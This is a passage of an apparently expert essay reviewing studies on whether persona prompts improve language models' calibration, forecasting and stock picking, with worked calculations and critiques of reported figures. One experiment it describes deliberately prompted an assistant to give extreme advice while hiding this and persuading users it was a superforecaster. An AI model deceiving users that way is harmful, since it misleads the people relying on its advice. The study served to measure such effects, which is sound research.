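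In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers told each model that it was a person of a particular race, gender and age group, then asked how many questions "you" could answer. Llama and Claude were less confident as women than as men, for example, while their accuracy barely changed. GPT-4o's confidence was nearly the same for all the personas. So a persona's description can change the confidence that at least some models state, but the researchers did not ask expert personas how many questions they themselves could answer.

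None of these experiments used the name of a famous scientist. A name like Linus Pauling's might lead a model to imitate a specific way of reasoning, which "an expert in chemistry" does not. It might also raise the model's confidence more, because many texts praise Pauling. A useful test would give a model the same questions under three prompts, one with a named chemist, one with an unnamed chemist and one with no persona, and ask how sure it was of each answer.

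### Asking for confidence separately from the answer

Xu, Wen and colleagues also propose a way to reduce overconfidence, which they call answer-free confidence estimation. The model first estimates how many of ten questions it can answer correctly, without answering any. It then answers them in response to a separate prompt.

To compare this with other methods, they used expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into groups with similar stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For *n* answers in *M* groups, where the group *B<sub>m</sub>* contains |*B<sub>m</sub>*| answers, the formula is

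$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 45 right, or 75 percent. It gives another 40 answers with 60 percent confidence and gets 24 right, or 60 percent. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and 0. Weighted by each group's share of the answers, they give an expected calibration error of 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points. Unlike the Brier score, this measure does not depend on whether the model's confidence is higher on its correct answers than on its wrong ones.

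The new method helped most on hard questions. With separate estimates instead of an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 48.5 to 16.1 points on GPQA chemistry questions and from 43.4 to 21.1 on GPQA physics. Averaged over all nine combinations of subject and level, its error fell from about 23 to 13 points, or by 43 percent. The paper reports Claude's reduction, 58.4 percent, as GPT-4o's, apparently because its results table swaps the two models' averages.

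The most striking results come from 100 questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options. The researchers put them to GPT-4o in three ways:

| What the model had to do | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and state its confidence in the answer | 31% | 87% |
| Answer ten questions and estimate how many were right | 36% | 78% |
| Estimate how many of ten it could answer, then answer them separately | 36% | 25% |

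The second method is the best comparison for the third, because both ask for a count out of ten. The model was equally accurate with both, but its confidence was 53 points lower when it gave the estimate separately. So most of the reduction came from separating the estimate from the answers rather than from asking for a count.

If the model had stated its average confidence for every answer, the ordinary prompt would have a Brier score of about 0.53 by the formula used earlier. That is more than twice as bad as the 0.25 from always stating 50 percent confidence. The separate estimates would score about 0.24.

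The paper lists a calibration error of 6 points for the separate SimpleQA estimates, which can't be right because expected calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, which is 11 points here. The model had also become underconfident. This was a bigger problem on easy questions, such as college biology, where Llama's calibration error rose from 1.4 points with an ordinary prompt to 17.1 with separate estimates.

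It is unclear why separating the two questions helps. The researchers suggest that producing an answer dominates the model's reasoning, so it defaults to a standard level of confidence. A simpler explanation may be that the chatbot still behaves like a text predictor. People who have just given a firm answer usually stand by it, so text containing such an answer is likely to continue with high confidence. This effect would be absent before the model has written an answer.

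Even when the researchers asked for estimates separately, the models gave higher accuracy estimates for experts than for laymen. A user who wants answers in an expert's style could instead ask for the estimate first, with no persona in the prompt. Accuracy barely changed between personas, so that estimate should be about as reliable for the answers the model gives as an expert as for those it gives without a persona.

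However, the estimate would indicate only how many of the ten answers to expect to be right, not which ones to doubt. All three main models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better or worse at predicting their own accuracy before they answer.

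## Superforecaster prompts on questions about the future

A model may have learned the answer to an exam question in training, but it can't have learned the outcome of an event after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. A persona can therefore improve forecasts of such events only by helping the model reason better or judge better how confident to be.

Researchers have mostly asked models to answer questions about the future as a superforecaster, a title that a tournament gave to its top scorers. This persona should be more likely than most to help, because people who write about superforecasters praise them for careful probabilities. But "superforecaster" describes a type of person, so most of these tests don't name anyone famous.

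### Thirty-eight prompts and a hundred questions

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared a plain request for a probability with 37 other prompts. The team, which included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two versions of Claude 3.5) on 100 yes/no questions that resolved in December 2024, months after any of the models' knowledge cutoffs. The questions included whether the company X would declare bankruptcy that year and whether a French airport would be warmer on 15 December than a week earlier. The models received no news or weather reports, which helps explain why many of their forecasts were close to 50 percent.

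The short persona prompt began, "You are a highly accurate superforecaster, known for making well-calibrated predictions." The table compares it with some of the other prompts. The last column gives the change in Brier score from the plain request, where a negative number is an improvement.

| Prompt | Average distance from 50% (points) | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 13.4 | – |
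| Be cautious of overconfidence | 13.7 | 0.000 |
| Take a deep breath | 14.6 | −0.005 |
| In how many of 100 similar cases would this happen? | 15.2 | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | 15.9 | −0.011 |
| You are a superforecaster | 17.1 | −0.001 |
| Reason step by step | 17.2 | −0.011 |
| Propose five answers and select the best | 17.5 | +0.033 |
| Update a prior probability by Bayes' rule | 19.9 | +0.030 |

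The persona made the forecasts bolder without making them noticeably more accurate. The change of −0.001 has an adjusted p-value of 0.997, so there is no evidence that it was more than chance. The average forecast stayed at 45.3 percent, so the persona pushed some probabilities up and others down.

The sentence about superforecasters probably caused much of the extra distance from 50 percent. The "deep breath" prompt had almost the same wording after its opening, but its forecasts were only 14.6 points from 50 percent on average. The average was 16.0 points when the prompt promised a $100 tip for a perfect forecast, shrinking to nothing at 50 percent. So calling a model a superforecaster moved its forecasts further from 50 percent than offering to pay it for extreme ones. However, the paper reports no significance tests for these distances, and the gaps between prompts ranked next to each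 other are small.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning, with no mention of an expert, also made the forecasts bolder by just as much. The persona may have worked in a similar way, by getting the models to write out an argument and then commit to it. Or the models may have associated superforecasters with decisive numbers. The averages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### What an unchanged Brier score can hide

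These results don't establish whether the persona made the models overconfident. Forecasts can move away from 50 percent for good reasons, and a steady Brier score doesn't show that the persona was well calibrated.

Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that every forecast is equally sure. Without the persona, the model gives 63.4 percent to whichever outcome it thinks more likely, and with the persona it gives 67.1 percent. It favours the same outcomes both times, and a share *h* of them happen. By the formula used earlier, the average Brier scores are

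$$h(1-h) + (0.634-h)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad h(1-h) + (0.671-h)^2.$$

If 63.4 percent of the favoured outcomes happen, the plain forecasts are perfectly calibrated and the persona is overconfident by 3.7 points, which worsens its score by 0.037², or about 0.0014. If 67.1 percent happen, the persona is perfectly calibrated and the plain forecasts are underconfident, which worsens their score by the same amount. The two scores are equal at the halfway point, when about 65 percent happen.

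The experiment could not detect a difference that small. Judging by the paper's other figures, the margin of error on each change in score is about ±0.01, roughly seven times the difference in this example. The unchanged score shows that the bolder forecasts did not make accuracy much worse overall, but they may still have been slightly overconfident. Schoenegger and colleagues report only Brier scores, which are not enough to tell.

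Two other prompts did more harm than the persona. Asking for five candidate answers made the forecasts almost as bold as the persona did, but raised the Brier score by 0.033. In the simple model, moving every forecast from 63.4 to 67.5 percent could raise the score by at most about 0.002 if the language model favoured the same outcomes. Most of the increase must have come from becoming surer of the wrong forecasts in particular, or from switching to the wrong side. The same is true of the prompt about Bayes' rule, even though good forecasters are supposed to update probabilities in light of new evidence. The researchers suspect that the models imitated the look of such reasoning without being able to carry it out.

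Telling the model to be cautious of overconfidence changed neither the boldness of its forecasts nor their accuracy. Users who worry that a persona prompt produces overconfident forecasts can't count on this instruction to correct them.

### A longer persona and a mention of Nate Silver

A single sentence may give a model very little to imitate, so in a second experiment Schoenegger and colleagues tried a much longer persona, along with 17 other elaborate prompts, on the same questions. They also added two OpenAI models trained to reason before answering, o1 and o1-mini. The long prompt described how superforecasters work and told the model to start from similar past events, adjust for the latest news, list the strongest arguments on each side and aim for the lowest possible Brier score. It also included Tetlock's ten "commandments" of good forecasting, such as breaking a hard problem into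 easier ones.

This changed the score by −0.002, again well within the margin of error. The models' training data almost certainly covered these methods already, and an instruction to adjust for the latest news is of little use when the model has no access to it.

A seven-step prompt from an earlier paper comes closest to a test of a famous name. It told the model to list reasons for and against an event, then think like a superforecaster such as Nate Silver, and later check whether its first probability was too confident. The Brier score rose by 0.004, which was not statistically significant. This result shows no sign of a large benefit from Silver's name, but the name was only a few words in a long list of instructions, so it may have had little influence, and its effect can't be separated from that of the other steps.

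In the main analysis of the second experiment, only a prompt written by real superforecasters clearly changed accuracy, making the Brier score worse by 0.023. The prompt asked for betting odds, then for new odds assuming that certain related statements were true, and finally for an overall judgment. Good forecasters may not know how to instruct a language model, even if they know what works for them.

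### Asking for base rates

A base rate is how often something happens in similar cases. If three of the last 60 governments in a country fell within their first year, the base rate for the next one is 5 percent. Superforecasters often start with the base rate before considering what is special about the case, and a user can ask a model to do the same without mentioning an expert.

The two prompts about base rates were among the best in the first experiment, improving scores by 0.014 and 0.011. Those gains are small compared with the models' average scores, which were between 0.208 and 0.227, and it is uncertain whether they are real. Neither is significant in the main analysis, which allows for the models having answered the same questions. In a simpler analysis, both prompts beat the plain request, with adjusted p-values of 0.022 and 0.036, but that analysis treats about 390 forecasts per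 prompt as independent when there were only 100 questions. If all four models miss the same surprise, their errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

The paper appears to correct twice for having tested so many prompts, which makes its main analysis look more negative than it is. For the question about 100 similar cases, it reports an adjusted p-value of 0.774, but the test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.01, or 0.13 after a single correction. For the other base-rate prompt, the p-value after one correction is 0.25. Neither result is significant, but 0.13 is much more encouraging than 0.774. For the short persona, one correction gives 0.93 instead of 0.997, which makes no practical difference. In the second experiment, however, combining the two prompts improved the score by only 0.004, and adding step-by-step reasoning to the historical-frequency prompt gave no improvement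 over the plain request.

Base-rate prompts could also help simply by lowering the forecasts. They reduced the average forecast from 45.3 to about 43 percent, and lower probabilities tend to improve the score when most of the events don't happen, even if the model is no better at predicting which ones will.

*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) tested PaLM 2, an older Google model, on 78 events from a prediction market among Google employees, starting just after the model's knowledge cutoff. With a basic prompt, the model scored 0.122, better than the market's 0.133 (lower scores are better). Every attempt to make it forecast more like an expert seemed to make it worse. It scored 0.148 with a forecaster prompt from earlier research, 0.156 with a base-rate procedure, and 0.171 when the forecasts of several invented personas were averaged.

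The researchers think the basic prompt did well because PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities and most of the events did not happen. Judging by the scores, only about a quarter did. To check, they also asked the model about the opposite of each event. It gave the original events an average probability of 25 percent and the opposites 60 percent, when the two figures should add up to 100. They also calculated a weighted score that gives equal weight to the events that happened and those that did not. On this score, the crowd of personas slightly beat the basic prompt, and the market beat both.

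The weighted score has its own bias. Someone who knows only that a quarter of the events will happen should say 25 percent every time. This gives an ordinary Brier score of 0.19 but a weighted score of 0.31, which is worse than the weighted score of 0.25 from always saying 50 percent. But the base-rate procedure did poorly on both scores, so this bias can't fully explain its failure. One older model did worse when asked for base rates, while four newer ones may have done slightly better. Asking for base rates is therefore worth trying, but the evidence for it is thin.

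### Advice from an assistant with an "impressive track record"

People often use a chatbot's forecast as advice and then make up their own minds. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, studied this with 991 participants in November 2023. Each participant could consult an assistant while forecasting six quantities for the end of that year, including the number of commercial flights in operation and the dollar-rouble exchange rate.

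One group's assistant was GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt that described it as "a seasoned superforecaster with an impressive track record" and explained good forecasting practice. A second group also had GPT-4 Turbo, but with a prompt telling it to ignore base rates, take an extreme position and admit no uncertainty. The prompt also told it to hide this and persuade people that it was a superforecaster. A control group had a much weaker model with instructions not to make forecasts.

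The researchers measured errors in a standard unit so that they could average them across the six questions. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecaster assistant and 0.64 with the deliberately bad assistant. The difference of 0.04 between the two GPT-4 groups was not significant (p = 0.391).

When the researchers asked each assistant for its own forecasts, the superforecaster version was closer to the truth on all six questions, so equally good forecasts do not explain this result. Its forecast of the number of migrants arriving in Europe by sea, for example, was off by 20 percent, while the bad assistant's was off by 471 percent. Participants must have discounted some of the worst advice, or benefited from the discussion as well as from the numbers.

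One question, about Bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the computing power behind the currency), strongly influenced the result. Many participants seem to have entered something like Bitcoin's price instead, which is smaller by many orders of magnitude. The bad assistant tended to give huge numbers, which apparently kept some people from making this mistake. Without that question, the superforecaster assistant reduced errors by 41 percent compared with the control group and the bad one by 29 percent, a significant difference (p = 0.024).

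There is a good case for leaving the question out, since it partly measured whether people understood it. But the researchers decided to do so after seeing the data, and with only six questions, dropping one can easily change the outcome. Among the remaining five, people with the bad assistant still did better on two, the ones about flights and an American share index.

Much of the 41 percent gain may come from having GPT-4 Turbo rather than from the superforecaster persona, because the control group had a different, weaker model that refused to forecast. The gap between 41 and 29 percent doesn't isolate the persona's effect either, because it compares a prompt designed to help with one designed to do harm. Isolating that effect would have required a group using GPT-4 Turbo with no special instructions. The experiment also can't show whether an assistant with a glowing record makes people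 overconfident, because participants gave numbers instead of probabilities.

### Simulating a panel of real economists

Another project gave models the names and careers of real forecasters. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected quarterly predictions from American economists since 1968. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024) built an artificial version of the panel. They collected the members' education, jobs, employers and countries of origin from LinkedIn pages and other public sources. In each prompt, they told the model that it was a particular member, by name, and gave it that member's biography, the economic data available at the time and the real panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter. The model, usually GPT-4o mini, then predicted 23 variables, such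 as inflation and unemployment, for quarters from 1999 to 2023.

The artificial panel's forecasts resembled the real ones and were often more accurate, especially several quarters ahead. To find out why, the researchers removed parts of the prompt. The errors grew only slightly without the personal characteristics, much more without the economic data, and most without the real panel's forecasts from three months earlier. In their 2025 slides, Hansen and colleagues suggest that those forecasts reflect human knowledge missing from the data, such as private information and intuition.

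The survey publishes its members' names and their individual forecasts but does not reveal who made which forecast, so outsiders can't check whether a simulated economist's forecast matches the real person's. A model has also probably learned little about most of these economists, since few are famous enough to have their judgment praised on thousands of pages.

The accuracy figures should also be read with caution, because GPT-4o mini's knowledge runs to October 2023 and nearly all the test quarters are earlier. The researchers told the model in the prompt not to use later information. When they asked it to recall the true values, its errors averaged 16 times those of its forecasts for the current quarter. They also checked its forecasts for 2024, which it could not have read about.

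The small effect of the biographies fits with *Prompting for Policy* (2025), which also had a model, GPT-4o, make economic forecasts as invented experts. Removing the persona descriptions changed the typical error by 0.01 percentage points (p = 0.31). A detailed biography seems to add very little once a model has the relevant data.

### Newer forecasting systems

In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) still ranked its professional forecasters ahead of AI. But on 5 September an AI system won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the best systems are now probably level with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, the source of the 100 questions in the prompt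 experiments, meaning that their scores are statistically indistinguishable.

The persona experiments used much weaker models, so their results may not carry over to these systems. But Telling the Future's explanation for the improvement doesn't involve personas. Its author, who works with one of the companies involved, thinks the new systems' main advantage is that they can do a week's research in half an hour and base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. He adds that they are still sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

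## Testing a simulated expert on events that have already happened

Waiting for new events is slow, so researchers often test simulated experts on past ones. They give a model the information available on an earlier date, ask for the expert's forecast or choice of shares, and compare the answer with what happened. Investors call this a backtest. Hindsight can spoil the test if the model's training data describes the outcome, or if the researchers chose the expert because they knew who turned out to be right.

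Even a few leaked outcomes can inflate a score. Suppose a model has learned the outcomes of 30 percent of the test questions and is right about 55 percent of the others. If it uses everything it has learned, its hit rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 68.5 percent. In general, a model that has learned a share *k* of the outcomes and is right about a share *a* of the rest will score

$$k + (1-k)a.$$

Outsiders rarely know *k*, so they can't use the score to calculate *a*, the part that would carry over to new questions.

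Choosing experts with hindsight can distort a test even if the model has learned none of the outcomes. In early 2006, anyone building a set of simulated investors would have wanted Bill Miller, who had just completed his fifteen-year winning streak. In 2008 his fund lost more than half its value. Someone building the set today can leave Miller out, include an investor who came through 2008 well, and run a backtest that covers 2008. The simulated investor will probably look good, because the builder chose the name and method knowing how that year went.

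### Stories set after the event

In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future When It Tells Stories Set in the Future About the Past*, the economists Pham and Cunningham (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on events from 2022. The models supposedly could not know about these events, because their training text mostly ended in September 2021. Sometimes the economists asked for a prediction directly, and sometimes they asked for a story set after the event, in which a character described what had happened. In one story, Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, talked about the past year's economy. GPT-4 was much more accurate with the stories, especially about the winners of the main Academy Awards.

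The result may be weak evidence about Powell's judgment. In the story he reports figures rather than forecasting them, and the real Powell's forecasts for 2022 were poor. In September 2021, Federal Reserve policymakers' median forecast for 2022 inflation was 2.2 percent, but the actual figure by the same measure was nearly 6 percent. A faithful imitation of Powell at that time would therefore have badly underestimated inflation.

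Leaked outcomes are another possible explanation. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the training data included a small amount of text from after September 2021. A story set in late 2022 steers the model toward text from that period, where any leaked facts would be. Will Smith won Best Actor and slapped a presenter on stage the same evening, so even a small amount of later text could easily have mentioned his win. But his film was first shown in early September 2021, and a good guesser could have picked him from the early reviews. The stories may also have helped because a chatbot trained to avoid predictions is less likely to avoid fiction.

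Janna Lu later tested the method on 464 questions from Metaculus and found that story prompts gave less accurate forecasts than direct ones (*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, 2025). Her questions were much more varied than a handful of film awards and economic statistics.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work reliably. *TimeChara* (2024) tested models playing fictional characters at a particular point in a story, such as Harry Potter in an early school year, by asking about things the character could not yet know. Across nearly 11,000 test questions, even GPT-4o often drew on later events in its answers. Breaking the task into steps, including one that checked when the event took place, reduced the mistakes without eliminating them. Such mistakes are easy to spot in a novel, where the plot is fixed, but much harder in a historical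 persona such as Kelvin's.

### GPT-4o as five investors

A test can avoid most leaks by using a period after the model's knowledge cutoff. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried this in *GuruAgents* with GPT-4o, whose cutoff OpenAI gives as October 2023. They had the model choose shares as Warren Buffett, Benjamin Graham, the hedge fund manager Joel Greenblatt, and Edward Altman and Joseph Piotroski, two academics known for formulas for assessing a company's accounts. The agents picked from the NASDAQ-100, an index of large non-financial companies, and revised their portfolios every quarter from late 2023 to mid-2025.

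The Buffett agent's prompt identified the model as Buffett, listed some of his maxims, including "Our favorite holding period is forever," and set out a scoring formula. Return on equity (profit relative to the shareholders' stake) made up 28 percent of the basic score, the company's ability to pay interest 22 percent, profit margin 18 percent, and how cheap the shares were only 10 percent. A company whose shares cost more than 35 times its annual earnings lost just 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 1.

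Kim and colleagues report that this agent earned 42.2 percent a year, compared with 29.4 percent for the NASDAQ-100 and 26.3 percent for the S&P 500. But the same results table lists an average annual return of 26.0 percent for the agent and 28.3 percent for the NASDAQ-100. These averages are the mean daily return multiplied by the number of trading days in a year, so they leave out compounding. Compounding can't explain the gap between the agent's two figures, because a steady daily return that adds up to 26.0 percent over 252 trading days compounds to only 29.7 percent, and any variation in the daily returns lowers that result.

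One can estimate the compound growth rate from the average annual return *μ* and the volatility *σ* (the standard deviation of the annual return):

$$e^{\mu - \sigma^2/2} - 1.$$

For the Buffett agent, *μ* is 0.2603 and *σ* is 0.1860, which gives 27.5 percent. I calculated the last column of this table from the published averages and volatilities.

| Portfolio | Reported annual growth | Growth implied by daily returns |
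|---|---|---|
| Buffett agent | 42.2% | 27.5% |
| Piotroski agent | 30.9% | 20.4% |
| Graham agent | 28.7% | 19.0% |
| Altman agent | 25.7% | 17.1% |
| Greenblatt agent | 19.4% | 13.0% |
| NASDAQ-100 | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| S&P 500 | 26.3% | 26.6% |

The two columns agree for the indexes but not for any of the agents. Measured in logarithms, each agent's reported growth is about 1.45 times the growth implied by its daily returns. This constant ratio suggests that the researchers calculated the agents' figures differently from the indexes' figures.

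The researchers could have compared the agents' total returns over about 17 months with annual returns for the indexes. Or they could have scaled the agents' daily returns up to 365 days instead of 252, since 365/252 is also about 1.45. In both cases the Buffett agent earned slightly less than the NASDAQ-100 and slightly more than the S&P 500, and the other four agents trailed both. But the 42.2 percent could be correct if the agents' daily data counted weekends as days with a return of zero, because the averages would then be too low by the same factor. Kim and colleagues say that their code and data are online, so somebody could settle this by recalculating the returns. Until then, the 42.2 percent is not good evidence that a simulated Buffett beats the market.

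### What did Buffett's name add?

Even if the 42.2 percent figure is correct, it does not show that the persona helped. Kim and colleagues attribute the differences between the agents to their prompts, which is plausible because each prompt contained a different formula. But they did not test the Buffett formula without Buffett's name and maxims, or run it as an ordinary program with no language model.

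The agent also seems to have departed from its formula. Under the prompt, it had to include every eligible company and weight each one by its score. With about a hundred companies, one with twice the average score would make up only about 2 percent of the portfolio. But the paper describes the Buffett agent's portfolios as relatively concentrated, with repeated large positions in companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. The prompt also required the model to do all the scoring internally and print only the final table, so it had to rank and rescale a dozen or more measures for each company without writing anything down. GPT-4o may have approximated the scores and favoured companies that its training text describes as wonderful businesses, in which case the model's general impressions explain the choice of shares better than the formula does.

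The test's design could still have given the agents the benefit of hindsight. The researchers published the formulas after the test period had ended, and nothing in the paper rules out that they adjusted the weights after seeing some results. They also don't say whether they used the index's membership as it stood each quarter. A later list would favour companies that had since grown large enough to join. Companies publish results weeks after a quarter ends, so an agent that buys on the last day of the quarter using that quarter's accounts has information that wasn't yet public. The researchers don't say how long the agents waited before buying. The headline result is also for the best of five agents, some of which would be expected to do well by luck.

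### Buffett's own holdings in the same quarters

Kim and colleagues name Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia as the agent's repeated holdings. Berkshire Hathaway, the company Buffett ran throughout this period, reports its US shareholdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter. Its filings list no shares in Microsoft or Nvidia, and they show that it was selling Apple. It held about 906 million Apple shares at the end of 2023, 789 million in March 2024, 400 million in June and 300 million in September. By June 2025 it held 280 million, so it had sold more than two thirds of its Apple shares in eighteen months.

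The agent, which had been instructed that its favourite holding period was forever, kept coming back to Apple while Buffett sold. Buffett did write that line, but it was a poor guide to what he would do. It comes from a 1980s letter about holding outstanding businesses, and people have repeated it ever since, while his many sales get less attention. Such selective retelling could make a persona follow an expert's reputation instead of the expert's actual behaviour.

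The more interesting difference is that the simulated Buffett owned Nvidia and the real one did not. Nvidia's share price more than tripled between September 2023 and June 2025, so the simulated Buffett probably made some of its profit from it. The prompt told the model to stay within its circle of competence, Buffett's phrase for the businesses he understands, but nothing in the formula measured whether Buffett understands a company. He has often said that he avoided technology shares because he didn't understand the businesses.

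Some of the mismatch was unavoidable. Apart from Apple, the agent could not buy most of Berkshire's largest holdings, such as American Express, Bank of America and Coca-Cola, because they trade on the New York Stock Exchange. It also had to keep all its money in shares, while Berkshire's cash and Treasury bills roughly doubled over the period to more than $340 billion. Berkshire's filings also don't separate Buffett's decisions from those of his two deputies, who managed part of the portfolio. A fairer comparison would let the agent choose from every US company and hold cash. For now, the experiment shows that a model can adopt Buffett's vocabulary and a formula somebody wrote for him, yet make different choices from his in the same quarters.

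### Longer tests of language models as investors

Seven quarters is a very short time for judging an investor, but many tests are shorter. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists nine earlier systems that use language models to trade. One was tested for three months on three shares, and several others for less than a year on fewer than ten. The shares were often well-known winners such as Tesla and Amazon. These systems don't imitate famous investors, but testing them raises the same problems.

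The researchers first repeated earlier tests on Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft for the six months from October 2022. Even on these favourable terms, a system called FinMem had a clear advantage only for Tesla, and older methods did as well or better on the other three. Li and colleagues then ran tests covering two decades and more than 100 companies, including ones that had since left the stock market, and the advantages reported in earlier studies shrank considerably. The language models were too cautious to match the index's returns when the market rose, and they lost heavily when it fell because they took too much risk.

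These longer tests also have a weakness, because they cover 2000 to 2024 and the models' training data covered most of those years. Li and colleagues gave the models only documents from before each test date, but this can't remove what the models learned in training. This leak should help the models, since one trained on accounts of the 2008 crash ought to avoid it more easily than one that wasn't. The advantages shrank anyway, which makes the negative result more convincing, although it also suggests that the models made little use of what they had learned.

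Li and colleagues cite a recommendation that a strategy be tested on at least three years of data if it trades daily, and on 10 to 20 years or more if it trades weekly or monthly. The GuruAgents changed their portfolios only quarterly, so their test contains very few separate decisions. Leaving out failed companies is a smaller problem. Older fund studies cited in the paper found that it raised measured returns by between 0.1 and 0.9 percentage points a year. That is much less than the gap of almost 13 points between the Buffett agent's headline return and the NASDAQ-100's, but large compared with the advantage most professional investors could hope for.

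### The Intelligent Livermore fund

A live fund is a cleaner test than any backtest because it trades before the outcomes are known. The Intelligent Livermore fund began trading in September 2024. According to Fortune, it uses ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and draws on the public letters, interviews and statements of investors including Buffett, Stanley Druckenmiller and David Tepper. Its founder, Doug Clinton, told the magazine that the chatbots could "replicate or pretend to be any investor". But in Intelligent Alpha's letter *Hello World* (2024), published a week after the launch, he wrote that the company inspires its AI to think like great investors and does not replicate them. He also noted that Jesse Livermore, the trader the fund is named after, made and lost many fortunes and ended his career in ruin.

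Intelligent Livermore ETF's *Prospectus* (2024) describes how the fund chooses its shares. A human analyst picks famous investors by comparing their records over at least five years with the market. A language model identifies four to six major trends in what those investors say and own. Three models then each build a portfolio of 20 to 30 shares, and the analyst removes any that don't fit the strategy and combines the rest. So the fund chooses its experts with hindsight, but the returns it earns afterwards show whether that helped.

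The Intelligent Livermore ETF lagged the market at first. Its annual report gives a return of 7.5 percent from the launch to 30 June 2025, compared with 11.3 percent for the S&P 500 and 11.9 percent for a global index, which is a better match for a fund that buys shares worldwide. The fund's turnover rate for those nine months was 264 percent, meaning that it replaced its holdings more than twice. Buffett, one of the investors it draws on, is famous for holding shares for many years.

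The fund did better after that. It dropped Livermore's name and its old ticker symbol, LIVR, on 29 September 2025 (ETF Flows, 2026). Unaudited accounts published under its new name, Intelligent Alpha Atlas ETF, show a return of 12.0 percent for the second half of 2025. In early June 2026, PortfoliosLab put its return over the previous twelve months at 31.8 percent, compared with 27.5 percent for the S&P 500.

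Over the whole period up to June, the fund and the market performed similarly. PortfoliosLab calculates an alpha of 0.56 percent a year, which is the return left after allowing for how strongly the fund moves with the S&P 500. If its index figures leave out dividends, which add a little over 1 percent a year, this advantage disappears. Trackinsight's *Intelligent Livermore ETF* (2026) shows that the fund's gain for the year had fallen from 13.0 percent in June to 10.7 percent by 23 October 2026. Compounding the returns for the three periods gives a gain of about 33 percent since the launch.

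Two years of roughly average returns don't establish whether the method works. They also don't show how much the famous investors contributed, because the fund mixes several of them, a human has the final say on its holdings, and nobody runs a matching fund in which the same three models choose shares without any famous names.

### What a fair test requires

Share prices are a poor way to test a persona because luck affects them so much. Suppose a simulated investor has a true advantage of 3 percentage points a year over the index, and that luck typically moves the yearly gap by 10 points in either direction. After *n* years, the average gap has a standard error of 10/√*n* points. The advantage would take about 44 years to reach two standard errors, the usual minimum for taking a result seriously.

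Questions with separate answers work much better. Suppose a model answers the same yes/no questions with and without an expert's name, and the two answers differ on 20 percent of them. If the questions' outcomes are unrelated, a true difference of 5 percentage points in accuracy reaches two standard errors with roughly 320 questions.

The events should happen after the model's training cutoff and after the date on which it answers. It is quicker to use questions that were settled between those two dates, but then researchers have to block web searches and check for leaks, for instance by seeing whether accuracy drops sharply at the cutoff. For an expert who died long ago, the only way to avoid leaks is to train a model entirely on text from before the events. That would be expensive, and the model would probably be weaker because it would have less text to learn from.

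Researchers should also publish the names, prompts and scoring rules before the outcomes are known, and report the result for every name. The list should include once-famous experts who later did badly, such as Miller. If a simulated Miller does as well as a simulated Buffett, Buffett's better record does not explain why his persona is useful.

Researchers could also test forecasts with the comparison suggested earlier for exam questions, between a named expert, an unnamed one and no persona, as long as every prompt contained the same information and asked for a probability. To find out what the name contributes, they would need two more prompts, one describing the expert's methods without a name and another attributing the same methods to an invented name. If the methods work equally well without the expert's name, a user can ask for the methods alone.

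To show that the model reproduces the expert's judgment, researchers must also compare its answers with those the living expert gives to the same questions on the same day, without seeing the model's answers. The model could be more accurate than the expert but disagree with the expert on most of the hard questions, in which case users would get good forecasts that don't reflect the expert's judgment.

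## Conditioning on a measured score instead of a name

A prompt could describe an expert by a measured score, such as an average Brier score over 300 forecasts, instead of a name. Such a score includes the misses that later texts leave out. But would a model given the score forecast as well as someone who had earned it? The closest case that researchers have studied in detail is models that play games for a stated reward.

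### How a model comes to copy luck

Some game-playing models learn from recordings of earlier games. Each recording contains the player's actions and the total reward, and the model learns to predict the actions from the reward. A user then states the reward they want, and the model takes the actions that usually went with that reward. The model is conditioned on a number instead of a name. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that this method can fail badly when the reward depends partly on chance.

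Suppose a player can take a safe action that always pays 1, or a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 1. The gamble's average payoff is

$$0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.4.$$

Of 1,000 recorded runs, 500 are safe and pay 1 each. The other 500 are gambles, of which about 50 pay 5 and the rest lose 1. Since every run that paid 5 was a gamble, a model asked for a payoff of 5 will gamble every time and lose 0.4 per run on average. Recording more runs wouldn't help, because all the runs that paid 5 would still be gambles.

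Even asking for a modest score can give poor results. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 1, and one of two gambles gives 1 half the time. A model asked for a reward of 1 picks that gamble a third of the time, and the gamble's losses bring the model's average reward down to −0.17.

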